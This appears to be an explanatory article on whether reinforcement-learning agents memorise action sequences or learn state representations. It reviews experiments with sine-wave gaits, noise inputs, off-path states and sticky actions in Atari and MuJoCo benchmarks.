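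The researchers tuned these numbers with CMA-ES, an algorithm that tries a batch of settings and draws the next batch from around those that earned the highest returns. It needs only the return of each episode. They compared the result with four methods that use observations: PPO, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Augmented Random Search (ARS). The first three train neural networks, while ARS makes random changes to a linear policy. Every method trained for one million steps.

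| Robot | Sine waves | PPO | DDPG | ARS | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 240 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 3,192 |

The sine waves beat PPO on three robots and SAC only on the Swimmer. Across all five tasks, Raffin and colleagues judge them comparable to PPO, better than DDPG and ARS, and clearly worse than SAC. The paper gives PPO the same mean and standard error on the Hopper as on the Walker, so one of those entries may be a copying error. On average, ARS had 7 times as many adjustable parameters as the sine waves, PPO had 800 times as many, and SAC had 27,000 times as many.

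SAC's lead may overstate the value of feedback, because sine waves are a tiny fraction of all possible action sequences and a better sequence might have closed part of the gap. When the researchers tripled the training budget, the policy's score rose from 1,235 to 2,130 on the Ant and from 2,400 to 4,003 on the HalfCheetah, still without any observations.

The method also benefits from human knowledge about walking, because the researchers chose a rhythmic formula in advance and the search only had to find a good rhythm. The details of the formula matter too. When they removed the shifts in timing between joints, the Swimmer's score fell from 356 to −82, because it can't swim with all its joints moving in unison.

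### Why the starting position hardly matters

These tasks differ slightly from the deterministic case in the previous section because the simulator makes small random changes to the robot's position and speed at the start of each episode. The best action sequence therefore varies slightly between episodes, but an agent that can't see the starting position must use the same sequence for all of them.

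This costs little if the robot's movements soon converge. Suppose a single number x describes the robot and changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = λxₜ + uₜ,

where uₜ is the action at step t and λ is a constant. If two robots start a distance d apart and receive the same actions, the actions cancel out when we subtract one equation from the other, and after t steps the robots are λᵗd apart. With λ = 0.9, an initial difference of 0.1 shrinks to 0.0005 after 50 steps. With λ = 1.1 it grows to almost 12, and the same sequence would produce completely different movements.

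A walking robot is much more complicated, but several things push it towards the first case. Friction and contact with the ground absorb small differences. The reward depends mainly on moving forward, so a stride that begins slightly early or late earns nearly the same. The most important reason may be that the sine waves don't drive the motors directly. A small controller converts each desired position into a turning force:

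force = kₚ × (desired position − actual position) − k_d × actual speed.

This controller pulls a joint back towards the planned wave when it is out of place, and the constants kₚ and k_d set how strongly the controller reacts. It therefore uses feedback from the joints, although the policy that produces the waves doesn't. Raffin and colleagues treat the controller as part of the environment because real robots usually accept position commands. This convention is fair, but the robots still rely on some feedback to move.

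The sine waves performed worse under large disturbances, when the researchers pushed the simulated robots in random directions about 50 times per episode. They also give a robot no way to recover from a fall.

Raffin and colleagues optimised an open-loop sine-wave gait in simulation for a cat-sized robot with four legs and springs in its joints, then ran it on the real robot. The gait reached 0.55 metres per second in simulation and 0.36 on the robot. SAC reached 0.81 in simulation but only 0.04 on the robot, because it had learned rapid, jerky commands that the motors couldn't follow well. The researchers deliberately trained without random variation in the simulator, and SAC might have transferred better with it. Still, an open-loop policy isn't always the more fragile one, because a smooth rhythm can tolerate differences between simulator and robot that a closed-loop policy fitted closely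 to the simulator can't.

### Continuing a rhythm from its first few beats

Raffin and colleagues wrote the rhythm into the policy by hand, whereas the agents in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* learn a rhythm on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated bodies. The model described earlier, which took over after the first 15 actions, is a sequence prior, meaning that it predicts the next action from the previous ones.

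One of the agents trains its policy and its sequence prior together. At each step it receives the adjusted reward

r − α [log π(a | s) − log φ(a | earlier actions)].

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigns to action a in state s, φ is the probability the sequence prior assigns to the same action from past actions alone, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment penalises the agent when the state leads it to an action that its past actions didn't predict. The average penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information between states and actions, so the adjustment in effect penalises the agent for using information from its observations.

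The agent responded by simplifying its movements. In some tasks it held certain motors at a constant value and switched others back and forth between two extremes. On the hopping, running and walking tasks, it earned roughly 75% as much reward as the best agent in the comparison.

A second prior, which involved no learning, came from LZ4, an ordinary file compressor that shortens data by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier copies. The researchers made each possible next action more likely the fewer extra bytes LZ4 needed to store it, which favours sequences that repeat earlier actions. On the running and walking tasks, LZ4 came close to the learned transformer, even though it had no information about the body or the reward beyond those first 15 actions. Once a good policy had started the rhythm, repeating it was enough to keep earning rewards.

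The method worked less well in a task where a simulated fish swims to a target. When the agent saw observations for 15 actions, uniformly random actions earned more reward than the transformer's sequence, but with 25, the transformer did better. This is probably because the target's position varies between episodes, so the agent has to use the first actions to find out which way the fish should go.

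These scores are not strictly open-loop, because the first 15 actions depend on the random starting state and carry some information about it into the rest of the sequence. In the running task, those 15 actions make up 6% of the agent's 250 decisions, and the agent makes the rest without using the observation.

### From a benchmark to a network trained on it

If an algorithm can reach a score while ignoring observations, an equal or lower score doesn't show that an agent uses what it sees. In the deterministic version of Space Invaders, the Brute scored 1,432 points with a fixed list of actions, while DQN scored 673. DQN may still have tracked the invaders and dodged their shots, but its score isn't evidence that it did.

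Researchers have to change a network's input to find out what it uses. Raffin and colleagues added noise to a single sensor on the simulated robots, or made it report a constant value. SAC's performance fell quickly, so it had come to depend on that sensor. The sine waves were unaffected because they use no sensors.

The researchers then trained SAC again with noise on the same sensor from the start. The new network learned to ignore that sensor and performed much better under the noise, which suggests that the first network had relied on a reading it didn't need.

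## Do neural networks trained on images ignore or merely recognise what they see?

Networks trained on images ignore what they see on some tasks and merely recognise it on others. On some simulated walking tasks, networks earned as much reward when given random noise as when given pictures of the robot. On Atari games they generally need the picture, but much of the evidence suggests that they use it to recognise familiar situations. A small change to the board can ruin their play.

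The design of a network limits how it can memorise. The standard DQN and PPO networks for Atari have no memory or step counter, and choose each action from the last four screens alone. If such a network ignored the screens, it would behave the same way at every moment, so it couldn't play a timed list of actions. To play a memorised list, it has to infer from the screens how far the game has progressed, which makes it a lookup policy.

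### Training on noise instead of pictures

In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) wanted to make standard tasks look more like the real world. Agents usually control the simulated MuJoCo robots Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Swimmer from joint measurements, but here they received stacks of four images, as DQN does, from a camera that follows the robot. In one version, the researchers replaced the floor with footage of driving cars from 840 videos. The agents earned similar returns with and without the footage, apart from small gaps on the HalfCheetah and Hopper, even though the footage should have made the robot harder to pick out.

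Zhang and colleagues suspected that the agents weren't using the pictures. They replaced every image with Gaussian noise, so that each pixel was an independent random number. They then trained new agents on the noise with PPO and Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a related method that also makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. With both methods, the policies learned from noise were as good as those learned from pictures. The researchers conclude that current algorithms solve these tasks by open-loop control, and they left the tasks out of the benchmarks they proposed.

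The agents are correctly described as "open-loop", but this doesn't mean that they memorised a sequence. Once the stack has filled, four frames of noise have the same probability distribution at step 10 as at step 500, so a network without memory chooses among its actions with the same probabilities at both steps. Suppose a 50-step task required pushing on every odd step and pulling on every even step. If the network pushes with probability p, it gets on average 25p of the odd steps and 25(1 − p) of the even steps right, a total of 25 out of 50 for any p. Consecutive stacks share three frames, so an action can depend on some of the same noise as the one before it, but this doesn't change the average.

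The noise-trained agents therefore reached their scores without keeping time, whereas even the sine waves that Raffin and colleagues used for walking need a clock. The experiment shows that reward failed to make the agents use the images. Zhang and colleagues suspect a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a much better one exists. This is plausible, since SAC scored several times as high as PPO on the Ant and the HalfCheetah when both had joint measurements.

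The experiment also leaves some doubt about whether the agents trained on pictures ignored them. These agents earned the same returns as the noise-trained agents, but they were different networks and might have reached those returns by using the pictures. A more direct test would take a network trained on pictures, stop its training and feed it noise. If its return stayed the same, the network had been ignoring the pictures.

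### Atari games with noise or traffic in the background

The results on Atari games were different. Zhang and colleagues chose 16 games, mostly with black backgrounds, and replaced the black pixels with driving footage while leaving the games' objects visible. They trained agents with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR, a variant of A2C that limits how far each update can change the policy. On four games they also tried a background of random noise that changed with every frame.

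In all four games, agents did best with the original background, worse with noise and worst with video. In Amidar, where the player traces the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies, PPO and ACKTR did almost as well with noise as without it, but much worse with video. In Beam Rider, no algorithm found a good policy with noise or video. Across all 16 games, video caused complete failure in some and only a small loss in others.

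Zhang and colleagues infer that most Atari games force an agent to interpret the picture, but that an agent may be playing open-loop in games where changing the background lowers its score only slightly. The first inference is sound within limits, because a policy that ignored the picture would have scored the same with any background. The second is weaker, because the game's objects were still visible and a network might have learned to filter out the background traffic.

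A large drop in score doesn't show how the network used the picture either. Changing backgrounds would disrupt a lookup policy, because familiar moments would no longer look the same, but they also make it harder to learn where the ball or the enemies are. Video may do more harm than noise because independent pixel errors partly cancel when a filter combines neighbouring pixels, while the cars in the video have edges and move, as game objects do. The scores for individual games also deserve some caution, because Zhang and colleagues got very different results from two published implementations of the same algorithms.

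### Reading progress from a scoreboard

A lookup policy needs something on the screen that marks progress. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) found several such cues in Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which the agent earns reward for moving to the right. The benchmark has 47 training levels and 11 test levels. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner, along with clouds and background textures.

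The researchers then trained an agent that received only the scoreboard, with Sonic and the level hidden. It still reached a reward of 5,000, the threshold at which they stopped training the ordinary agents.

This result is much closer to a memorised sequence than the noise result is, because the agent can use a timer to identify which step it has reached. A policy that reads only the timer is formally closed-loop but behaves like an open-loop one. If Sonic gets stuck for a second, the timer keeps running and the next actions come too early. Clouds are a more useful cue, because they slide backwards only as Sonic moves forwards. A lookup policy that used them would wait until Sonic was moving again.

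However, the scoreboard-only agent may not have stored a separate list for every level. The timer starts at the same value in all of them, so at first the agent cannot tell which level it is playing. It might instead have found one routine that works fairly well in most levels, such as running right and jumping often.

Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training to test whether it harmed ordinary agents. The average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a network like DQN's and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a deeper design called IMPALA, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The scoreboard had therefore lowered the agents' test rewards somewhat, but hiding it closed only a small part of the gap to 5,000. Other cues, such as the clouds, and differences between the levels may each explain some of the rest.

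### Why training doesn't remove a useless cue

Song and colleagues also use a simple control problem to show how a network can come to depend on such cues. In its smallest version, the state is a number s, the agent chooses a number a, and the cost is ½(s + a)², so the best action is a = −s. The agent observes x = s, which always gives the state, and y = cs, an incidental cue where c is +1 in some levels and −1 in others.

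The policy is a = w₁x + w₂y, and the agent trains in one level, where c = 1. Since x and y are equal there, a = (w₁ + w₂)s, and any two weights that add up to −1 give a perfect score. Training usually adjusts weights by gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Both weights start at zero and receive identical adjustments, so both end at −½. In a level where c = −1, the two terms cancel and the agent does nothing, despite its perfect training score.

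Song and colleagues prove more generally that, for a single decision and one training level, gradient descent can't remove the part of the policy that depends on the cue. When they simulated longer tasks, the gap between training and test costs grew roughly with the square root of the number of incidental values in the observation. In the small example, adding a second training level with c = −1 would solve the problem, because only w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 0 work in both levels.

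Song and colleagues tested how many levels a network can memorise when it depends on incidental cues. They hid the reliable part of the observation and showed only an image that scrambled the state differently in each level. No single rule could decode all the images, so the network had to learn each level separately. On the simple control task, the DQN-style network could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorise even 2.

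These limits are far below the earlier storage estimate of 8,500 levels for a DQN. The tasks differ, because decoding scrambled images is harder than storing a list of 50 actions. Still, the largest network, with 823,000 weights, memorised less than the smallest, with 600,000, so a network with room for the lists won't necessarily store them during training.

### Cues that come from the agent's own habits

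Some cues, such as a scoreboard, are part of the game, but an agent's own behaviour can also create them. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. In one of their mazes, a green or purple signal at the start tells the agent which of two goals will earn the reward. The signal then disappears, so the agent has to remember the colour. But once it always takes one path for green and another for purple, it can tell the colour from its location and no longer needs to remember it.

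The researchers trained PPO agents in this maze and tested them in a version with a patch of ice that pushes the agent from one path to the other. Once the agents had settled on their usual routes, they could no longer choose the correct goal in the icy version, because they were now in a location associated with the wrong colour. Hiding the agent's location, as Song and colleagues hid the scoreboard, wouldn't help, because the agent needs it to find its way.

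Memory can also make networks depend on the past unnecessarily. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) examined agents with memory that learn from pixels, using games that come in two versions, one where the current picture contains everything the agent needs and one where it doesn't. Saliency maps showed that the networks stored and recalled earlier information in both versions. Networks with memory could in principle count steps for themselves, so training on noise could reveal a timed sequence in them, but not in networks without memory.

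### Putting trained agents in unfamiliar positions

If an agent has only learned to recognise its usual path, it should fail when someone moves it off that path. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with an improved version of DQN and their own copy of Amidar, which lets researchers change the board. The game is deterministic and normally starts from the same position. Its five enemies follow a fixed timetable, so their positions indicate how much time has passed.

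The researchers created off-path states, which the agent could have reached but normally didn't, in three ways:

- Four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over from positions in 75 of their longer games.
- The agent took over partway through games played by differently trained agents.
- The agent played normally for 100 to 900 steps, made 10 or 20 random moves, and then continued.

They also created states that no sequence of actions could produce from the usual start. They removed enemies, moved one enemy along its route, added a line to the grid, marked up to four lines as already traced, or started the player somewhere else.

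These impossible states caused the worst failures. In one example, the researchers marked a single line as traced before the game began. The agent had slightly less to do to finish the level, but its reward fell by a factor of about ten. With lines already traced or a new starting position, the agent often stood still until an enemy caught it. Other agents could learn to play well from such positions. Those trained from the start with traced lines scored 77% as much as the original agent did in the ordinary game, and those trained with random starting positions scored 90% as much.

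Witty and colleagues also compared the activity in the network's last layer with its activity during training. The two were least alike in the conditions where the agent played worst. This fits a lookup policy, which has no stored action for an unfamiliar moment. But the agent's episodes were consistently longer from the off-path states than from the impossible ones. It could therefore handle some departures from its usual game, so the results don't show that it had learned only one path.

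Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) ran a larger test on simulated robots in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, using joint measurements instead of images. They trained 160 agents and let each one take over from the others in the middle of a successful run. An agent failed if the robot fell. The table gives the failure rates for agents trained with SAC, PPO and TD3, a refinement of DDPG, when they took over from agents trained with the same algorithm. The figures in parentheses are the failure rates when agents continued from their own states.

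| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% (0.9%) | 60.5% (0.6%) | 81.6% (3.9%) |
| Walker2d | 26.9% (0.8%) | 36.9% (0.3%) | 70.1% (0.0%) |
| Hopper | 32.6% (0.4%) | 19.8% (0.5%) | 56.5% (0.9%) |
| Ant | 2.7% (0.6%) | 10.0% (1.1%) | 3.5% (1.0%) |

The four-legged Ant is hard to knock over, so its low failure rates may be due more to its body than to its training. On the Humanoid, each agent had learned to balance by holding its upper body in a particular posture. When one agent took over from another, it first had to move the robot from the other agent's posture to its own, and the robot often fell.

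Lan and colleagues suggest that the agents had memorised actions for a limited set of states instead of learning to balance. That may be too strong. An agent that had learned to balance only near its usual postures could correct small wobbles without recognising exact states, and still be unable to recover from a very different posture.

### How exploration pushes agents beyond one path

The strongest reason to doubt that ordinary agents memorise a single path is that they rarely follow one exactly during training. Suppose an agent with three possible actions picks one at random on 10% of its steps. A third of these picks will match its usual choice, so it departs from its plan about 3.3 times on average in a 50-step episode, and completes only about 3% of episodes without departing at all. A fixed list of actions would often fail under these conditions, so training favours a policy that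 can recover.

Suau and colleagues saw this effect in the maze with the coloured signal. Even DQN with a small memory could handle the ice when 10% of its actions stayed random. PPO also stopped losing performance on the ice when they replaced 20% of its actions with random ones during training. Random actions weren't enough in another maze, where the agent has to collect a key and then open a door. This is probably because the agent always started next to the key, so a few random moves would almost never take it to the door without the key.

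Exploration also helped in Amidar. When Witty and colleagues began each training game with 50 random actions, the agent scored almost twice as much as the original agent from human positions and in all the impossible states, and it scored higher in every condition. More training did not have the same effect, and agents that trained for less time did slightly better in unfamiliar states.

*Explore-Go* (2024) offers one explanation of why random moves in the ordinary game should help with a board that the agent could never have reached. In its toy example, the background colour happens to match the correct action on the agent's usual path. An agent that trains only on that path can learn to follow the colour. If it visits more positions, it sees the same correct action against different colours and becomes more likely to ignore colour. Wider experience can therefore improve the agent's representation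 as well as make more states familiar.

Witty and colleagues found some evidence against this. They froze the layers that process the image and retrained the rest of the network on a version of Amidar with different enemy movements. Agents that had explored more did not do consistently better. Exploration had improved their play without clearly making their visual features more useful for a new task, so they may simply have learned to recognise more situations.

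Lan and colleagues widened training in another way, by sometimes restarting an agent from states it had visited earlier in training. In most settings, this cut SAC's failure rate in the relay test to less than a third, without reducing its ordinary performance. Since the same algorithm could handle many more states, the original failures came largely from training on a narrow range of them.

The training signal may matter too. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, shows that using advantages instead of raw returns gives less weight to the agent's most common experiences. If a representation doesn't distinguish between several states, the advantage of taking a particular action in one of them is

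A = (1 − p)(Q − Q̃).

Here p is the share of the agent's experience under that representation made up of this state and action, Q is their expected return, and Q̃ is the average return of the alternatives. The difference in returns shrinks to a hundredth of its size if p is 0.99, but stays almost the same for a rare alternative with p = 0.01. In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped with departures from their usual path, while agents trained with raw returns did not. Using advantages can't be a complete solution, because PPO already does so and still failed in the earlier mazes. Suau found that batch size and the way an implementation rescales advantages also affect what the network learns.

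DQN has the best record on Atari. Its scores barely drop when the game makes its actions unreliable, which would ruin a fixed list of actions. This and its partial success in states off its usual path suggest that DQN learns to handle situations near that path, even if it doesn't handle altered boards.

### Which tests can tell the policies apart

One simple test is to record an agent's actions and replay them without observations. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) did this in a physical experiment where an agent learned to increase drag by controlling a flow. The researchers replayed each recording five times under closely matched conditions, and the average performance was similar to the agent's own. Yet observing the flow had helped the agent find a good policy. Replay therefore shows whether the environment is predictable enough for a fixed list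 of actions to work, but not whether the agent was using one.

The other tests measure different things. Some train a new network, which measures what the task requires, while others change the input or position of a trained network.

| Test | Expected result | Policies it can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Replay recorded actions in a deterministic game | All three policies match their original score | None |
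| Train a new network on noise or a scoreboard alone | Shows what score is possible without the full picture | None, because it tests the task and not the original network |
| Train with noise or video in the background | An open-loop policy is unaffected, and the others may score lower | A large drop rules out an open-loop policy, but a small drop is ambiguous |
| Feed noise to a trained network | Only an open-loop policy keeps its score | Open-loop from the other two |
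| Hide a timer or scoreboard from a trained network | A lookup policy that relies on it fails | That kind of lookup policy from the other two |
| Move a trained agent to a reachable off-path state | A state representation helps, and a lookup policy copes only if the state is familiar | State representation from the other two, if training didn't cover the new state |
| Change the board in a way the agent could never cause | Success requires a representation that also covers the change | Success points to a state representation, but failure doesn't rule out one that works only in the original game |

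## Which kinds of randomness expose a memorised sequence?

Randomness exposes a memorised sequence best when it disturbs the agent's actions throughout the episode. Randomising only the start is weaker, because an agent can memorise a separate sequence for each start. "Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" recommends sticky actions, which sharply reduce the Brute's scores and barely affect DQN's. But a lookup policy can also cope with sticky actions, so passing this test doesn't show that an agent has learned a state representation.

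### Two evolved players

Hausknecht and Stone looked for a disturbance that would hurt an agent known to memorise but not one that doesn't. They compared two agents whose networks came from an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the highest-scoring networks and makes altered copies of them. Memorizing-NEAT evolved on deterministic games. Randomized-NEAT evolved on the same games, but a random action replaced its choice on 0.5% of frames. When nothing was random, randomized-NEAT scored lower than memorizing-NEAT.

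The researchers ran both agents on 61 Atari games with three kinds of randomness:

- **Random starts.** The agent does nothing for a random number of steps between 0 and 499, then plays normally.
- **Random actions.** On each frame, a random action replaces the agent's choice with probability ε.
- **Random repeats.** With probability ε, the game carries out the agent's last action for an extra frame.

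Random starts changed memorizing-NEAT's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. But they also hurt randomized-NEAT's scores badly. This makes sense because 499 idle frames last more than eight seconds, and neither agent had trained from the positions that result.

Random actions severely reduced memorizing-NEAT's performance even at ε = 0.005, which is about 18 random actions a minute at 60 frames a second. Random repeats harmed memorizing-NEAT just as much but had very little effect on randomized-NEAT, so they distinguished the two agents best.

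A likely reason is that a repeated action is one the agent chose a moment ago. If it was sensible then, it is usually still harmless one frame later, and an agent that reacts to the game can correct the small error. A random action may be one that no sensible player would choose. The difference hardly matters for a memorised sequence, because either disturbance puts the game in a state the rest of the sequence wasn't designed for.

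### How sticky actions work

Machado and colleagues turned random repeats into a standard feature of the ALE. On every frame, the environment executes

- the agent's new action with probability 1 − ς
- the previously executed action with probability ς.

The recommended value of ς, the stickiness, is 0.25. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, this was the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no lag in the controls.

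If the agent keeps requesting a new action, the probability that the action starts exactly k frames late is ςᵏ(1 − ς). With ς = 0.25, the action starts on time 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time and two frames late about 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or less than six milliseconds.

Most Atari agents use frame skipping, choosing one action for several frames, usually four. The environment applies the sticky rule separately on each frame. Once the new action starts, it continues for the rest of the block, because the previous action and the chosen one are now the same. A block of four frames therefore misses its new action entirely only when all four frames stick, which has a probability of 1 in 256.

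Sticky actions add the last executed action to the state, because that action now affects what happens next. The agent doesn't observe it directly, but with a frame skip of four it is nearly always the one the agent requested. Machado and colleagues wanted to keep this addition as small as possible, avoid making the games harder for agents that don't exploit determinism, and avoid changes to the emulator.

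The game Q\*bert illustrates a reason to prefer sticky actions to random delays. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by hopping off the edge. With sticky actions, an agent can hop towards the edge and request "do nothing" before it lands. The old action is unlikely to persist until landing, so the agent usually stops in time. With a random delay, the old action continues until the delay ends, even if the agent has already requested a different one, so the character is more likely to jump off.

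### The arithmetic of a memorised list

Sticky actions make a difference only when the requested action changes. If the list reads "right, right, right", repeating the previous action produces the same result. A list with c changes of action is therefore executed exactly as written with probability

0.75ᶜ.

| Changes of action in the list | Probability of exact execution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 24% |
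| 10 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 50 | about 1 in 1.8 million |

A list with 20 changes will have five late ones on average. The actions after a late one still arrive on schedule, but the errors can add up. A paddle that starts moving one frame late may stop short of its planned position, and the next late action moves it from there.

The formula gives the probability of an exact replay, but in some tasks an inexact replay can also score well. A walking robot may earn nearly as much reward if one step begins slightly late, while a paddle that misses the ball by one pixel loses the point.

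The first row of the table is a loophole because, as Hausknecht and Stone note, random repeats have no effect on a policy that always selects the same action. Norton (2026) reports in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that pressing "up" on every frame of Freeway scores about 65% of the optimal reward without using the screen. Sticky actions can't reduce that score, because the action never changes. The Brute averaged only 1.1 points in deterministic Freeway, so its search had missed this simple sequence, which would have earned far more.

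### What happened to the Brute and DQN

Machado and colleagues repeated their five-game comparison with sticky actions. Each cell gives the average score without sticky actions, then the score with them.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
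| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score. DQN's largest loss was 11%, in Asterix, and that drop of 378 points was smaller than the standard deviation of 420 between its runs without sticky actions. In Space Invaders, the Brute went from twice DQN's score to about a fifth of it.

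The Brute failed because it could no longer repeat its best game. If a delayed action changes the screen image, the Brute ends up on a different branch of its history tree. If its best path contains 20 changes of action, it can follow that path to the end in only about one episode in 300. In the other episodes, it reaches a history it has never seen and plays at random from there. Machado and colleagues had given the Brute a way to handle randomness by estimating the probability of each outcome from past experience, but it rarely visits the same history often enough to do this.

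The researchers trained all three algorithms with sticky actions before scoring them in the sticky games. The DQN results therefore show that DQN can learn a policy that copes with late actions, but not that the networks trained without sticky actions had learned one. Testing that would require training a network in the deterministic game and then switching on sticky actions without further training.

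Norton tested three networks that play Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Their image-processing layers had fixed random weights, and PPO trained only the layers after them. When Norton added sticky actions at the usual probability of 0.25, the networks lost between 41% and 93% of their reward. Their policies had depended heavily on the exact timing of a deterministic game, even though the networks had no step counter to tell them when to play each action in a memorised list.

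Other Atari networks may not lose this much, since Norton tested three networks of an unusual design on one game. Breakout may also be particularly sensitive, since DQN's performance fell in only three games, Breakout, Gopher and Pong, in Machado and colleagues' 60-game benchmark with sticky actions.

Norton's results also suggest that sticky actions may make a game harder. The networks with fixed image layers didn't learn Breakout at all when stickiness was 0.25 from the beginning, but they did when Norton raised it gradually as their play improved. Networks whose image layers could learn succeeded with 0.25 throughout, so the extra difficulty may matter mainly for weaker learners.

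In their paper on the Dopamine software library, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) tested whether sticky actions change which algorithm scores best. They compared DQN with Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores, although Rainbow seemed to do better with them in Space Invaders. Rainbow beat DQN with or without sticky actions.

A broader comparison in the same paper, however, shows that the ranking of algorithms can depend on the protocol. In Seaquest, an algorithm called C51 was far ahead under the settings its developers had published. Under Dopamine's standard settings, which include sticky actions, another algorithm called IQN took the lead. These settings also differed in how much the agents explored and when episodes ended, so sticky actions may not be responsible for the change.

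### Why random starts let memorisation through

Researchers have added randomness in several other ways, each with a different weakness that an agent can exploit by replaying memorised actions. The table draws on the comparison by Machado and colleagues.

| Method | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Random number of idle steps at the start | One list for all episodes | One list for each start |
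| Starts taken from human games | One list for all episodes | One list for each start |
| Random actions | Exact replay of almost any list | Short lists, or lists that tolerate occasional wrong actions |
| Random frame skips | Lists that need exact timing | Constant actions and lists that tolerate drift |
| Asynchronous play | Lists that need exact timing, if delays vary enough | Any list, if communication is fast and regular |
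| Sticky actions | Lists with many changes that need exact timing | Constant actions and lists that tolerate short delays |

Idle steps at the start of an episode, usually called no-ops, are the oldest of these methods still in wide use. The common setting draws the number of idle steps from 0 to 30. This creates at most 31 different starts, and everything after the start remains deterministic. An agent can therefore store one action sequence for each start, which takes little memory, and use its first observations to identify which one to play.

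The Brute can exploit this because its tree also records screens. If two starts look different, they lead to separate branches, and it can search each one as if it were a separate deterministic game. If they look the same at first, the branches separate as soon as the screens differ. The Brute is then no longer strictly open-loop, because it uses the screen to identify the start, but it still replays a memorised sequence after that. The search is slower because its decisions are divided among the starts. With 31 equally likely starts, the 10 million decisions it made in training would leave about 320,000 for each. With 500 starts, as in Hausknecht and Stone's test, they would leave only 20,000 for each.

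In some games, the idle steps don't even produce different starts. Machado and colleagues say they have no effect in Freeway. The Farama Foundation lists games, such as Breakout and Tennis, that stay frozen until the player presses a button. Waiting before that press may change nothing unless a hidden counter keeps running.

Researchers take human starts from different moments in games people have played, so the agent begins in more varied positions. This better tests whether it can handle unfamiliar states. But if the same starting positions are available during training, the Brute can learn a list of actions for each of them too. Choosing the positions without bias is also difficult, and scores from different positions aren't comparable. For instance, an agent that starts late in a game of Pong may no longer be able to score 21 points.

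Neither kind of random start interferes with the agent's control after the game begins, so an agent can still exploit bugs that require perfect timing, as Machado and colleagues report for Q\*bert.

### Disturbances that last the whole episode

Random actions can occur throughout the episode, so memorising a separate list of actions for each start is no longer enough. Unlike sticky actions, they can disrupt a list even where it repeats the same action, so the chance of an exact replay falls with the length of the list rather than the number of times the action changes. But they also lower the scores of good players. In Q\*bert, an agent can lose a life to one random hop near the edge, however well it understands the game.

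Random frame skips vary how long each action lasts. Under the older Gym settings that the Farama Foundation documents, an action lasts two, three or four frames with equal probability. A list of 100 actions then takes 300 frames on average, with a standard deviation of about eight frames, so the timing of a memorised sequence gradually drifts from the original. With sticky actions, the agent still requests each action at its planned time. Random frame skips may therefore be the harsher test of timing in a long episode.

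But the agent can't react to anything that happens while an action is running, even when that action lasts longer than usual. The varying length also complicates discounting, because the same number of decisions can cover different amounts of game time. And every new action takes effect immediately, which gives the agent perfect reaction time.

An asynchronous environment keeps running while the agent chooses an action. Communication delays vary from moment to moment with robots and in games such as Minecraft and StarCraft. The varying delays discourage memorisation without any artificial rule, but how much they vary depends on the computer and the network connection, so other researchers can't easily reproduce the result. On a fast enough connection, the environment may become deterministic again.

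Hausknecht and Stone suggest two-player games as another natural source of randomness, because the opponent's behaviour can vary. But a computer opponent that follows fixed rules in a deterministic game would respond to the same actions in the same way.

All of these methods either change the start or interfere with the agent's actions. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark built on modified Atari games, also includes randomness that doesn't depend on what the agent does. It distinguishes random events from concept drift, a change over time in how the environment behaves. Sticky actions leave the game fully deterministic for an agent that holds one action throughout, but an unpredictable event in the game can still require that agent to react.

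### What passing the test proves

An agent that does well with sticky actions can tolerate small timing errors. It may still lack a state representation, because the errors usually leave it close to its normal path, where a lookup policy already has a stored action.

The two-lane corridor from the first section makes this concrete. The agent has to move forward twice, switch lanes to avoid an obstacle and then move forward to the goal. Suppose each step lasts one frame, stickiness is 0.25 and the agent is idle before the first step. The three policies then reach the goal within the twelve-step limit with these probabilities:

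| Policy | Probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| Open-loop | 45% |
| Lookup | 97% |
| State representation | 97% |

The lookup policy does so well because sticky actions never take it to an unfamiliar cell. If the switch comes late, the agent bumps into the obstacle and stays where it is, so the policy selects the switch again. If the switch repeats, the agent returns to a cell in the upper lane where the policy has also stored the right action. The lookup policy and the policy with a state representation choose the same action in every cell they reach, so a test with sticky actions can't distinguish them, although only the second policy reaches the goal when the obstacle moves.

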